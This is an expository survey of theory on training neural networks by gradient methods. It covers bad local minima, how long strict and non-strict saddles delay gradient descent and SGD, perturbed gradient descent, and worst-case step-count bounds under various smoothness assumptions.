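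With B = G = 1, the online-learning term falls to 0.02 after 10,000 steps. For a similar guarantee on the original architecture, meeting the gradient condition alone could take 2 × 10¹⁶ steps. The new result uses neither L nor ρ, and the inner network doesn't have to be differentiable in its own weights.

However, the proof allows the inner network to change in any way, so it cannot show that training makes this network useful. A direct linear connection can also improve the landscape. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) considers targets built from units whose weight vectors lie in one plane. With a learned linear term, every local minimum with non-negative output weights fits such a target exactly.

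### Runs that pass bad minima, and runs that don't

A loss landscape can have many bad local minima that training almost never reaches. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, prove this for networks with one input, one output and h hidden units. Each unit's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Gradient flow adjusts only the biases, which are the constants added to the units' inputs and to the output. The proof assumes that the target function is increasing and piecewise polynomial.

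There are positive constants c and κ such that, with probability at least 1 − ch^(−κ), the loss of a network of width h is at most ch^(−κ) + C/t at every time t, where C depends on h and the random start. A wide enough network, trained for long enough, is therefore very likely to get close to zero loss from a single start, even though many bad local minima remain.

The starting point is unusual because the input weights can be around a million when h = 100, which makes each unit almost a step function. The network's output is a rising staircase with fixed step heights, and training moves the steps sideways. In Ibragimov and colleagues' simulations of deeper networks, training all the weights with SGD or Adam also led to good points that were not global minima.

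Boursier and Flammarion prove that training can fail on only three data points. They train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units by gradient flow from small random weights, with each unit's output weight at least as large as the length of its input weight vector. For an open set of datasets, the network converges to the least-squares line, which has positive loss, although two ReLU units could fit all three points exactly. The result requires the initial weights to be below a certain scale. Apart from a standard factor of 1/√m, that scale doesn't depend on the number of units m, so adding units doesn't prevent the failure.

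While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and every active unit with a positive output weight turns towards the target-weighted average of the inputs. These units then grow together and behave like a single unit active on all three points. Once they have fitted the least-squares line, adding a unit with a negative output weight would raise the loss whatever its direction, so no such unit grows.

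In one experiment the points were (−0.75, 1.1), (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.125, 0.8). Even with 200,000 hidden units and 2 million steps, the network ended at the line, which predicts between 0.64 and 0.69 at all three points. Although the network has 600,000 weights for three examples, its tangent kernel is singular at the end of training. Every active unit is linear on the data, and each input has only two coordinates (the number itself and a constant 1 for the bias), so the three outputs' derivatives span at most two dimensions. The proof uses a version of the PL condition, with the loss of the line in place of f*, to show that training converges exponentially fast to the line instead of a global minimum.

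The limit can be a saddle or a local minimum, depending on where training starts. Whether training fails also depends on how the layers are balanced. If some units start with output weights that are too small, training on the three-point data reaches a global minimum. But on a harder dataset of 40 points, a run from such a start still failed, ending with the equivalent of five units when the target had eight.

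### How often training reaches each minimum

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) revisit the two-layer ReLU networks of Safran and Shamir and group their bad minima by how many of the learner's units point away from the target units. These units don't turn around because the other units compensate for their error. Huang and colleagues followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, with 17 target units and Gaussian inputs.

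| Misdirected units at the end | 17 learner units | 18 learner units | 19 learner units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminates the endpoints with a single misdirected unit, but some with two or more remain. With two extra units, training still ends at a bad minimum in 36 of the 10,000 runs. The claim that all local minima are global is therefore false here, but it would correctly predict the outcome of more than 99% of runs. The exact shares are less certain than they appear in the table, because in a comparison of optimizers that Huang and colleagues also report, plain gradient descent succeeds in only 77.5% of runs with 19 units. The shares come from simulations, and no theorem yet gives the probability of reaching each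 minimum.

Training can take an indirect path even when there are no bad minima. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* proves that when two ReLU units learn two others and the initial weights are small, both units first turn towards the direction halfway between the targets, which brings them close to a saddle. From typical starts, they later separate and reach a global minimum. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes a single unit whose landscape has no bad minima when the data are unlimited and Gaussian. If the unit starts at a large angle to the target, its bias makes a long detour, which could take it outside the range of a bounded dataset.

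Training may also reach a low loss long before the network has the property one wants. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two ReLU units that classify the points −1 and 1 under an exponential loss. The best decision boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. For almost every start with loss below 0.5, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is now the number of steps.

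The boundary is the difference between the two biases divided by the difference between the two input weights. The bias difference settles at a constant, while the weight difference grows like ln t. In 10,000 runs from a standard random start, 2,368 reached a small loss. In about a tenth of these, the constant was at least 1, so getting the boundary within 0.01 of the best position would require a weight difference of about 100 and more than 10⁴⁰ steps. The loss falls roughly as 1/t but never reaches zero, so no theorem about global minima could describe this outcome.

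### The objection that the settings are narrow

The positive results cover either very wide networks or special cases. Ibragimov and colleagues train only biases, and Shamir has to change the architecture. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* lists further restrictions in earlier work, such as nearly perpendicular target units, modified algorithms and starting points close to a solution. A proof about the path of the weights in one such setting may not carry over to another.

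This objection has less force against the negative results, since one counterexample refutes a general claim. Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example refutes the claim that enough width always leads to zero loss, and the failure persists under small changes to the points. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that the slow dynamics they study can also arise in a small part of a larger network, though they prove the slow rate only for two units.

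The best reply in defense of the positive results is that one can check the PL condition on a real run. If zero loss is possible, the ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f) at each step is the largest μ for which the condition holds there. Computing this ratio requires only the loss and gradient on the full training set, whereas a landscape theorem's assumptions may concern regions that the run never visits. But a ratio measured during one run doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed. That guarantee still requires a theorem about random starts, and the general theorems of this kind require very wide networks.

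## How long saddle points delay training, and whether they are strict

The three approaches first differ in how they treat saddle points. Theorems about local minima rely on the result that gradient descent almost surely avoids strict saddles in the limit, but every real run stops after finitely many steps.

Near a saddle at x = 0 where the loss has curvature −0.1 along the coordinate x, each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 1.01. A run that starts at x = 10⁻⁶ needs about 1,400 steps to reach x = 1. Starting ten times closer to x = 0 adds about 230 steps, and a run that starts exactly at x = 0 never leaves. For roughly the first 1,150 steps of the run from 10⁻⁶, the slope along x is below 0.01 in magnitude, so if the other coordinates have settled, each of these points is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01.

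Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, give a general formula for the time gradient flow needs to escape a saddle, about (1/γ) ln(1/x₀), where γ is the downward curvature and x₀ is the starting offset. Because this time grows only logarithmically as x₀ shrinks, one strict saddle hardly delays a run that starts at a random point. If x starts uniformly between −1 and 1, half of all runs leave the saddle above within 70 steps, and only one in a million starts within 10⁻⁶ of x = 0. Long delays arise when earlier training has pushed x close to zero.

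### A chain of saddles

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* constructs a loss on which gradient descent is delayed at d saddles in turn, where d is the number of weights. At the first saddle the loss curves downwards along x₁ with strength γ and upwards along every other coordinate with strength L. At the second it curves downwards along x₂ instead, and so on.

While the run leaves the first saddle, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + ηγ and every other coordinate by 1 − ηL. If this takes t₁ steps, x₂ is multiplied by (1 − ηL)^t₁ overall. Before the run can leave the second saddle, x₂ must grow back by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step, which takes at least (L/γ)t₁ steps. The total is then at least (1 + L/γ)t₁ steps, and x₃ has been shrinking throughout. Each further saddle multiplies the total by at least 1 + L/γ.

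In the published construction, L/γ is about 2.7, so the total number of steps grows at least 3.7-fold per saddle. Gradient descent needs more than 130,000 steps to reach a minimum with 10 weights, and about 10²⁸ with 50. In exact arithmetic, it still almost surely avoids converging to a saddle, because no coordinate ever becomes exactly zero, but rounding on a computer can break this guarantee. In the paper's simulations, the step size halves the shrinking coordinates at every step, and 64-bit arithmetic rounds a number that starts near 1 to zero after about 1,075 halvings. If the run then reaches a saddle it can leave only along that coordinate, it stays there.

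The construction joins the quadratic pieces with polynomials so that the loss is bounded and both L and ρ grow at most polynomially in d. Gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and a similar result holds for Gaussian starts. The exponential delay occurs with probability one here, although Mudrik and colleagues describe it as a matter of worst-case starting points. Gradient descent with occasional random perturbations reaches a minimum of the same loss in polynomially many steps, because each perturbation restores the coordinate that had shrunk.

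The example shows that smoothness assumptions do not rule out such chains, but it does not show that network losses have them. Its minima lie outside the region where training starts, and the paper leaves open whether the delay persists when they lie inside. The paper also cites the matrix square-root problem, where gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from saddles and converges quickly. Still, a theorem about local minima combined with almost-sure avoidance of saddle points cannot exclude the exponential delay. Excluding it requires a separate argument about the particular loss.

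### Perturbed gradient descent

In 2017, Jin and colleagues proved that small random perturbations remove the delay for every loss with finite L and ρ. Their algorithm works as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

1. Run gradient descent with a step size proportional to 1/L until the gradient is shorter than about ε.
2. Record the current point and add a vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius about ε/L.
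3. Run plain gradient descent for about L/√(ρε) steps.
4. If the loss has fallen by at least about √(ε³/ρ), continue. Otherwise stop and return the recorded point.

If ε is at most L²/ρ, the returned point is approximately second-order stationary with probability at least 1 − δ. The main part of the proof shows that if the Hessian at the recorded point has an eigenvalue below −√(ρε), the loss almost certainly falls by the required amount in step 3, so the algorithm doesn't stop there.

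A run gets stuck only if the perturbation lands in an unlucky part of the ball. On a quadratic loss with one negative eigenvalue, that part is a flat slab of points with almost no displacement along the corresponding eigenvector. When the Hessian varies, the slab is curved, and Jin and colleagues call it a "thin pancake". They don't know its exact shape but can bound its thickness by comparing two runs.

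A shorter version of the argument, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, starts from the fact that gradient descent cannot travel far without lowering the loss. By the descent lemma, a step of length s with step size 1/L lowers the loss by at least Ls²/2. Adding up t steps gives

‖wₜ − w₀‖² ≤ (2t/L)(f(w₀) − f(wₜ)).

Suppose two runs start in the ball, separated only along the eigenvector, and neither lowers the loss by √(ε³/ρ) within L/√(ρε) steps. Both then stay within about √(ε/ρ) of where they started. Over that distance the Hessian changes by at most about √(ρε), and the logarithmic factors in the algorithm's settings reduce this to a small fraction of the downward curvature. So the gap between the runs grows by a factor of nearly 1 + √(ρε)/L per step. Eventually the gap is too large for both runs to have stayed that close to where they started, so at least one must have escaped.

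Any line through the ball in the direction of the eigenvector therefore meets the stuck region only within an interval of length at most δ′r/√d, where r is the ball's radius and δ′ is the chance of failure allowed for one perturbation. A random point in a d-dimensional ball typically has a component of about r/√d in any given direction, so it lands in the stuck region with probability at most δ′. With a million weights and δ′ = 0.01, the region's thickness is at most a hundred-thousandth of the ball's radius. Making it this thin takes few extra steps because the gap between the runs grows exponentially, so the step count depends on d only logarithmically.

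Each escape lowers the loss by about √(ε³/ρ) and takes about L/√(ρε) steps, so the loss falls by about ε²/L per step on average. Up to a constant, the descent lemma gives the same rate for points with a large gradient. The loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so the run needs about LΔ/ε² steps. For L = 10, ρ = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, an escape takes 100 steps and lowers the loss by 0.001, so there are at most 1,000 escapes and 100,000 steps.

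The logarithmic factors are large, though. The proof multiplies the step count by χ⁴, where χ is at least 3 ln(dLΔ/(ε²δ)). For these numbers, with a million weights and δ = 0.01, χ is about 90 and χ⁴ is about 65 million, so the bound is more than 6 trillion steps, before further constants. Jin and colleagues believe that at least one factor of log d is unavoidable, because the best known methods for principal component analysis, a special case, also have one, but they leave the proof open.

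### Where the proof uses the Lipschitz Hessian

The constant ρ cancels from LΔ/ε² and survives only inside the logarithms, but the proof depends on it being finite in several places.

| Step of the proof | Uses ρ | What fails if ρ is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| A large gradient lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L) per step | no | nothing |
| The curvature test is set at −√(ρε) | yes | no finite threshold ensures that a downward bend lasts long enough |
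| A run that hardly lowers the loss stays close to its start | no | nothing |
| Two nearby runs separate exponentially | yes | the downward curvature may end before they separate |
| The stuck region is a thin slab | through the separation | the bound on its thickness |
| Each escape lowers the loss by about √(ε³/ρ) | yes | escapes can have arbitrarily little effect on the loss |

The 2017 proof follows the runs on a quadratic approximation of the loss, so it also needs a finite ρ to show that the loss itself falls when the approximation does.

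A function of one weight shows why a finite L is not enough. Let f(w) = s² cos(w/s). Its second derivative is −cos(w/s), so L = 1 for every s, and the curvature at the local maximum w = 0 is always −1. The third derivative reaches 1/s, so ρ = 1/s. Moving from the maximum to the nearest minimum lowers the loss by only 2s², or 2/ρ², which is 0.000002 for s = 0.001. If the only assumption is L = 1, s can be arbitrarily small, so no amount of downward curvature guarantees a fixed drop in the loss.

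The perturbations must also be random. Dragomir and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any deterministic method needs at least on the order of d loss values, gradients or Hessian-vector products to escape a saddle. Mudrik and colleagues propose a deterministic method consistent with this bound. It adds a penalty on the Hessian's negative eigenvalues to the loss, so a saddle generally stops being stationary. But it assumes the loss has four continuous derivatives, and computing all the eigenvalues takes on the order of d³ operations per step, or 10¹⁸ for a million weights.

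Dragomir and colleagues also object to perturbed gradient descent as a practical method. It requires choosing ε in advance and setting the step size, noise and waiting times from Lipschitz constants that are usually unknown. If the perturbations continue, the weights never settle. Their own trust-region method, which minimises a quadratic model of the loss within a limited distance at each step, adds noise to the starting point of that inner minimisation. The inner solver amplifies the noise near a saddle and damps it near a minimum, so the run can converge. However, the method relies on the stronger assumptions described earlier, which the two-weight network violates.

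### Stochastic gradient descent

The best-understood version of SGD for escaping saddle points adds artificial noise to the noise SGD already has. Jin and colleagues showed in 2019 that if every step also includes a small Gaussian perturbation, SGD reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in about ε⁻⁴ steps, as many as it needs to reach a small gradient alone, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires the gradient on each individual example to be Lipschitz. Without that condition, their bound is d times larger, where d is the number of weights. With L = 10, Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound for a million weights rises from about 10⁹ steps to 10¹⁵.

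Without added noise, the known bounds rely on an assumption about the noise that comes from the data. Jin and colleagues report a 2018 result by Daneshmand and others that a variant of SGD needs about ν⁻⁴ε⁻⁵ steps if the gradient noise at every saddle has variance at least ν along the direction of escape. In general ν shrinks like 1/d, where d is the number of weights, so the bound becomes d⁴ε⁻⁵, which is 10³⁴ steps for a million weights and ε = 0.01. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* conjectures that SGD from a random start also takes exponential time in the worst case, unless it has noise in every direction.

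At many saddles in networks, the gradient noise is zero in the directions along which training could escape. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call a saddle type II if every example's gradient is zero there along all directions of non-positive curvature. They trace most such saddles to symmetries of the network, such as the freedom to swap two hidden units. The origin of the two-weight network is a type-II saddle for any training data, because the derivative with respect to each weight is a multiple of the other weight.

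Near a type-II saddle the noise multiplies the offset instead of adding to it. In one dimension, a step with step size η multiplies the offset by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss on the example drawn. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the offset in this linearised model converges to zero in probability exactly when

E[ln|1 − ηh|] < 0.

This can hold even if the average curvature is negative. Suppose the two-weight network has two equally likely examples, both with input 1, and with targets 0.6 and −0.5. Along the line v = w, the curvatures of their losses at the origin are −1.2 and 1, so the average is −0.1, as at the saddle that opened this section. With step size 0.1, each SGD step multiplies the offset from the origin by either 1.12 or 0.9. The product of these factors is 1.008, so the offset grows in the long run and SGD escapes. With step size 0.2, the factors are 1.24 and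 0.8. Their product is 0.992, so the offset shrinks in the long run. Full-batch gradient descent with step size 0.2 multiplies the offset by 1.02 at each step and escapes.

On the line v = w, the higher-order terms of this loss also push inwards, so SGD with step size 0.2 converges to the saddle with probability one from any start on that line close enough to the origin. In the linearised model, the average offset grows by 2% per step because a few runs drift very far, even though the offset shrinks in almost all the others. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that averages are the wrong measure of stability here. In higher dimensions they use the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance from the saddle. They prove that the saddle attracts the linearised dynamics exactly when this rate is negative (leaving aside the case where it is zero).

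In the example, the loss at the origin is 0.305, only slightly above the minimum of 0.3025. The effect matters more when the training examples disagree strongly but still contain something to learn. For small step sizes, Ziyin and colleagues approximate the threshold as twice the average downward curvature divided by the average of h², which gives 0.164 here, while the exact value is 1/6. SGD escapes when the step size is below the threshold. It also escapes in the theorem for perturbed SGD, which uses a step size smaller than 1/L by a factor of about 1 + σ²/ε². A strict saddle is therefore harmless only under a condition on the step size or the noise, and theorems about the landscape include neither condition.

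### Saddles that are not strict

The bounds above concern saddles with a negative eigenvalue, and deep networks have others. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have non-strict saddles, and the loss near the origin shows why. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, expand the squared loss of a network with N weight matrices as

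½‖Y‖² − ⟨W_N···W₁X, Y⟩ + ½‖W_N···W₁X‖².

The middle term is a product of N matrices, so it has degree N in the weights, and the last term has degree 2N. If N is 2, the middle term determines the Hessian at the origin, which has a negative eigenvalue provided that XYᵀ is not zero. If N is 3 or more, the Hessian at the origin is zero.

This makes escape much slower. When the two-weight network, with loss (vw − 1)², starts at v = w = 10⁻⁶ with step size 0.1, each step multiplies both weights by about 1.2, and escape from the origin takes about 75 steps. In the three-weight network, with loss (uvw − 1)², a weight of size t grows by only about 0.2t² per step, so escape from the same starting weights takes about 5 million steps. With four weights, the growth is 0.2t³ per step and escape takes 2.5 trillion steps. With three or more weights, the delay grows as a power of one over the starting weight,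 rather than as the logarithm of that ratio. Perturbed gradient descent may also return the origin in these networks, because the origin is a second-order stationary point, although the loss there is 1 and the minimum is 0.

Achour and colleagues prove that gradient flow still avoids many of these saddles. They describe a position near the saddle by its distance r and its direction z, a point on the unit sphere. This rescaling is called a "blow-up" and replaces the saddle with a whole sphere of directions. Close to the saddle, the loss differs from its value there by about rᵏp(z), where k is the lowest order at which some derivative is nonzero and p is a function on the sphere. Gradient flow moves z downhill on p, and r grows wherever p(z) is negative. A run that converges to the saddle must therefore eventually approach it along a direction z where p is stationary and not negative. Achour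 and colleagues call the saddle weakly strict if p has a direction of negative curvature at every such z. The same reasoning as for ordinary strict saddles then shows that almost every run avoids it.

At the origin of the three-weight network, p(z) is −2uvw on the unit sphere. It has 14 stationary points there: six on the coordinate axes, where p is zero, and eight on the diagonals. All six axis points have directions of negative curvature, as do the four diagonal points where p is positive, so the saddle is weakly strict and attracts almost no runs. In one dimension, the sphere is two points, so p has no directions along which to curve. The saddle of x⁴/4 + x³/3 at 0 can therefore attract every run that starts to its right.

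The theorem also assumes tameness, which requires the stationary points of p to be isolated. The three-weight network meets this condition. For deep linear networks in general, Achour and colleagues prove that the origin is weakly strict whenever XYᵀ is not zero, and that any saddle where exactly k weight matrices are zero is also weakly strict. But tameness fails at the origin if any hidden layer has two or more units, because rotating that layer's units turns one minimum of p into a continuous family of minima. They conjecture that, for analytic losses, even without tameness, almost every run avoids any bounded connected set of weakly strict saddles that isn't part of a larger set of stationary points. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns gradient flow in the limit and doesn't bound how long saddles can delay training, which the three-weight example shows can be very long.

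### Plateaus made by splitting a unit

Saddles in nonlinear networks also come in continuous families. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study widening a trained network by copying a hidden unit. Both copies keep the original incoming weights w, and their outgoing weights are λv and (1 − λ)v, where v is the original outgoing weight, so the network's output doesn't change. If the original weights were a stationary point, every value of λ gives a stationary point of the wider network, and these points form a line. Dividing the unit into more copies gives a plateau of higher dimension.

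Ding and colleagues sort the plateaus by whether they contain only local minima, only saddles, or a mix of both. Splitting a unit at a saddle always gives a plateau of saddles, while splitting one at a non-degenerate local minimum gives either a mixed plateau or a plateau of saddles. Local maxima don't occur, because a network's loss can have a local maximum only where it is locally constant.

The outcome depends on a matrix they call the inner Hessian. For two copies, one can find its role by moving their incoming weights apart, by a and −λa/(1 − λ), so that the first-order changes in the output cancel. If eₖ is the error on example k and σ″ the second derivative of the activation function, the loss changes to second order by

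½ · λ/(1 − λ) · aᵀMa, where M = v Σₖ eₖσ″(w·xₖ)xₖxₖᵀ.

The factor λ/(1 − λ) is positive when λ is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If M has both positive and negative eigenvalues, moving the copies apart in a suitable direction lowers the loss for every λ other than 0 and 1, so those points are strict saddles. If all the eigenvalues of M are positive, the same argument shows that the points are strict saddles only when λ is below 0 or above 1. If all the eigenvalues are negative, it shows this when λ is between 0 and 1.

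A bad local minimum of a narrow network usually acquires directions of escape when the network gets wider, which helps theorems about wide networks. But stationary points on a plateau are never isolated, so they don't meet the conditions of Dragomir and colleagues. A mixed plateau also contains saddles with arbitrarily weak downward curvature near the places where it turns into local minima, so for any positive ε, some of these saddles pass the curvature test. At λ = ½ the two copies are identical and receive the same gradient on every example, so the noise in SGD cannot separate them. Saddles there are the type-II saddles that Ziyin and colleagues describe.

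### Why higher-order tests don't help

One way to detect non-strict saddles is to test third and fourth derivatives as well. A third-order test would reject x³ at 0 and the origin of the three-weight network, since both have a nonzero third derivative in a direction where the curvature is zero. According to Jin and colleagues, Anandkumar and Ge gave an algorithm in 2016 that finds third-order stationary points in polynomial time. But a third-order test would not reject the origin of the four-weight network, where the first three derivatives are all zero.

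A fourth-order test would detect that saddle, but such a test is NP-hard in general. The first three derivatives of the polynomial built earlier from a graph vanish at the origin, so checking the fourth-order condition there means deciding whether the polynomial is ever negative, which is as hard as deciding whether the graph has a large stable set. Jin and colleagues credit the hardness result, for every order from four up, to a 2000 paper by Nesterov, while Furman and colleagues cite Anandkumar and Ge for the fourth order.

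These are worst-case results, and the saddles of a particular network may be easier to recognise. It is still unknown whether a simple variant of gradient descent can do what Anandkumar and Ge's algorithm does in the third-order case. Jin and colleagues think it unlikely that the extra computation would again grow only logarithmically with the number of weights.

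## What each smoothness assumption buys in training steps

The guarantee that perturbed gradient descent escapes saddles assumes that the Hessian has a finite Lipschitz constant ρ, but the step count still grows as ε⁻², as it does for plain gradient descent. Other algorithms use the same assumption both to escape saddles and to lower the exponent of 1/ε below 2.

The table shows how many steps the best known methods need in the worst case to reach an ε-stationary point, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. τ is the Lipschitz constant of the third derivatives, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The last column gives the number of steps when ε is 10⁻³ and every other quantity is 1.

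| Assumption | What the method computes | Steps | Steps at ε = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gradient | exact gradients | LΔ/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Lipschitz gradient and Hessian | exact gradients | L^(1/2)ρ^(1/4)Δ/ε^(7/4) | 180,000 |
| Lipschitz gradient, Hessian and third derivatives | exact gradients | L^(1/2)τ^(1/6)Δ/ε^(5/3) | 100,000 |
| Lipschitz Hessian | gradients and Hessians | ρ^(1/2)Δ/ε^(3/2) | 32,000 |
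| Convex loss, Lipschitz gradient | exact gradients | (LΔ)^(1/2)/ε | 1,000 |
| Lipschitz gradient | noisy gradients | LΔσ²/ε⁴ | 10¹² |
| Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, widely spread noise | noisy gradients | 1/ε^(7/2) | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mean-squared smoothness | noisy gradients | 1/ε³ | 10⁹ |

None of these step counts grows with the number of weights d, except through logarithms. But the number of steps needed to find a point whose loss is within ε of the global minimum grows exponentially with d in the worst case.

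Nesterov and Polyak's cubic regularisation achieves the ε^(−3/2) rate when the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ. A step of length r lowers the loss by at least ρr³/12 and leaves a gradient of length at most ρr². If the new gradient is still longer than ε, then r exceeds √(ε/ρ), so the step lowered the loss by more than ε^(3/2)/(12√ρ). If the loss starts at most Δ above its lowest value, there can be at most 12Δ√ρ/ε^(3/2) such steps. But each step uses the full Hessian, which has 10¹² entries for a network with a million weights.

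### How a chain function proves a lower bound

To prove that no method can beat a rate, one needs losses on which every method is slow. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, use a chain of T coordinates:

f(w) = −Ψ(1)Φ(w₁) + Σ [Ψ(−wᵢ₋₁)Φ(−wᵢ) − Ψ(wᵢ₋₁)Φ(wᵢ)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to T. The function Φ rises smoothly from one level to another. Ψ is exactly zero up to ½ and positive beyond it.

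At the origin, the gradient points along w₁ because every other term is flat. The derivative with respect to w₂ stays zero until w₁ exceeds ½ in size, the derivative with respect to w₃ stays zero until w₂ does, and so on. An algorithm that changes only coordinates where it has seen a nonzero derivative can therefore start changing at most one new coordinate per query. Higher derivatives don't help, because they are zero too. At each of the first T queries, then, at least one coordinate is still zero. Some partial derivative exceeds 1 in size wherever any coordinate is smaller than 1 in size, so the gradient is longer than 1 at all of these queries.

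Rescaling the chain gives the rates. A chain of T coordinates has a total drop in loss of at most 12T. Stretching it by a factor s and multiplying its height by a scales the gradient by a/s, the Hessian by a/s² and the third derivatives by a/s³. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, a can be at most proportional to Ls². Keeping the gradient above ε then requires s to be about ε/L, so each coordinate uses about ε²/L of the available loss Δ. The chain can therefore have about LΔ/ε² coordinates, which matches the rate of gradient descent.

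If the Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ instead, a is proportional to ρs³ and s is about √(ε/ρ). Each coordinate uses up about ε^(3/2)/√ρ of Δ, so there is room for about √ρΔ/ε^(3/2) coordinates. This matches the number of steps cubic regularisation needs, up to constants. Gradient descent and cubic regularisation are therefore both optimal up to constants under their own smoothness assumptions, even among methods that compute all derivatives.

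An algorithm might also guess undiscovered coordinates. To prevent this, Carmon and colleagues rotate the chain in a space with more dimensions. Against a deterministic algorithm, they choose the rotation so that each hidden direction is perpendicular to all the queries made before its discovery, which takes 2T + 1 dimensions. Against a randomised algorithm, they use a random rotation, and their proof needs about T² log T dimensions to ensure that a guess has almost no component along a hidden direction.

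Faster methods exist when there are few weights. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a randomised method needs only about ε^(−4/3) gradients for a function of two variables with a Lipschitz gradient, or 10,000 at ε = 10⁻³. This advantage disappears quickly as the number of weights d grows. One quasi-Newton method, which estimates the Hessian from past gradients, needs about d^(1/4)ε^(−13/8) gradients under a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian. According to *Improved Gradient Complexity for Quasi-Newton Proximal Extragradient Methods via Certified Curvature Reuse* (2026), this improves on ε^(−7/4) only when d is below ε^(−1/2), or about 32 weights at ε = 10⁻³.

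### Why a Lipschitz Hessian permits acceleration

A method that computes only gradients needs both L and ρ to be finite. Every quadratic has ρ = 0, but its L can be arbitrarily large, and *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) shows that without a limit on L, no bound on the number of gradients holds for all quadratics.

When both constants are finite, the loss is close to a quadratic over short distances. Within √(ε/ρ) of a point, the Hessian changes by at most √(ρε). If no direction in that region curves downwards by more than about √(ρε), adding a small quadratic term makes the loss convex there, with curvature between roughly √(ρε) and L. Gradient descent takes about L/√(ρε) steps to get near the minimum of the modified loss. Momentum methods, which carry part of each step over into the next, take only about the square root of that number.

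If some direction curves downwards more strongly, moving along it lowers the loss. Carmon and colleagues' "convex until proven guilty" algorithm therefore runs a momentum method until its measurements show that the loss is not convex, and then uses the downward curvature. In either case the loss falls by about ε^(3/2)/√ρ per episode, so the run has at most about √ρΔ/ε^(3/2) episodes of √L/(ρε)^(1/4) steps each. Multiplying the two gives the ε^(−7/4) rate. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 10⁻³, this is about 32,000 episodes of five or six steps.

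In *Gradient Descent Achieves O(ε^(-7/4)) Convergence*, He and Jiang (2026) proved, with the help of GPT-6.2 Astra Ultra, that gradient descent can reach the same rate without momentum if its step sizes vary. A step longer than 2/L can raise the loss, but it is safe after the right earlier steps. One of their schedules uses step sizes of 1, 2, 1.17, 1, 6.83 and 1 times 1/L. On a quadratic, the fifth step would multiply the gradient by −5.83 in a direction of curvature L, but the first step has already reduced the gradient in that direction to zero.

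These six step sizes add up to 13/L. As long as the gradient stays above ε, the six steps lower a quadratic loss by at least as much as the descent lemma guarantees for 13 ordinary steps. A longer schedule has 30 steps, with sizes that add up to 199/L. On a general loss, the Hessian changes between steps, and the resulting errors grow as ρεm⁴/L², where m sets the length of the schedule. This limits m to about (L²/(ρε))^(1/4). With L = ρ = 1 and ε = 10⁻³, this limit gives the six-step schedule, so the gain is small. The algorithm also needs the values of L, ρ and ε in advance.

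Earlier momentum methods with this rate check the run at every step and erase the accumulated momentum when the check fails. Hermant and colleagues remove the check by drawing the momentum parameters at random. Their guarantee holds on average over a set of runs, and the probability that a run falls in this set can be made close to 1. For small enough ε, the constant in their bound is about 56, compared with about 2,234 in the best earlier bound.

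Even a constant of 56 matters at ordinary tolerances. With L = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻³, the accelerated bound gives about 10 million steps, while the bound of Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues for ordinary gradient descent gives 1.3 million. The accelerated bound is smaller only when L²/(ρε) exceeds about 3 million, which for L = 10 and ρ = 1 means ε below 0.00003. Actual runs can take far fewer steps than either bound.

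### Closing the gap between 12/7 and 7/4

For almost nine years, nobody knew whether a method using only gradients could improve on the ε^(−7/4) rate when the Hessian is Lipschitz. The best known lower bound was ε^(−12/7), from Carmon and colleagues' second paper. At ε = 10⁻³, the two rates give about 180,000 and 140,000 steps.

Their proof uses a chain that hides its coordinates only from gradients:

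½(w₁ − 1)² + ½Σ(wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ)².

A single Hessian would reveal every link in the chain. To make the chain harder, Carmon and colleagues add a non-convex term of strength μ for each coordinate, with its minimum at 1 and a steep slope between 0 and 1. Until an algorithm discovers the last coordinates, the values along the chain must fall from 1 to 0 somewhere. If they fall over m coordinates, the quadratic links force a gradient of about (m + 1/√μ)^(−3/2), and the added terms force one of about μ√m. As m grows, the first bound falls and the second rises. They balance when m is about 1/√μ, so the gradient is never much smaller than μ^(3/4). After rescaling, this gives the exponent 12/7.

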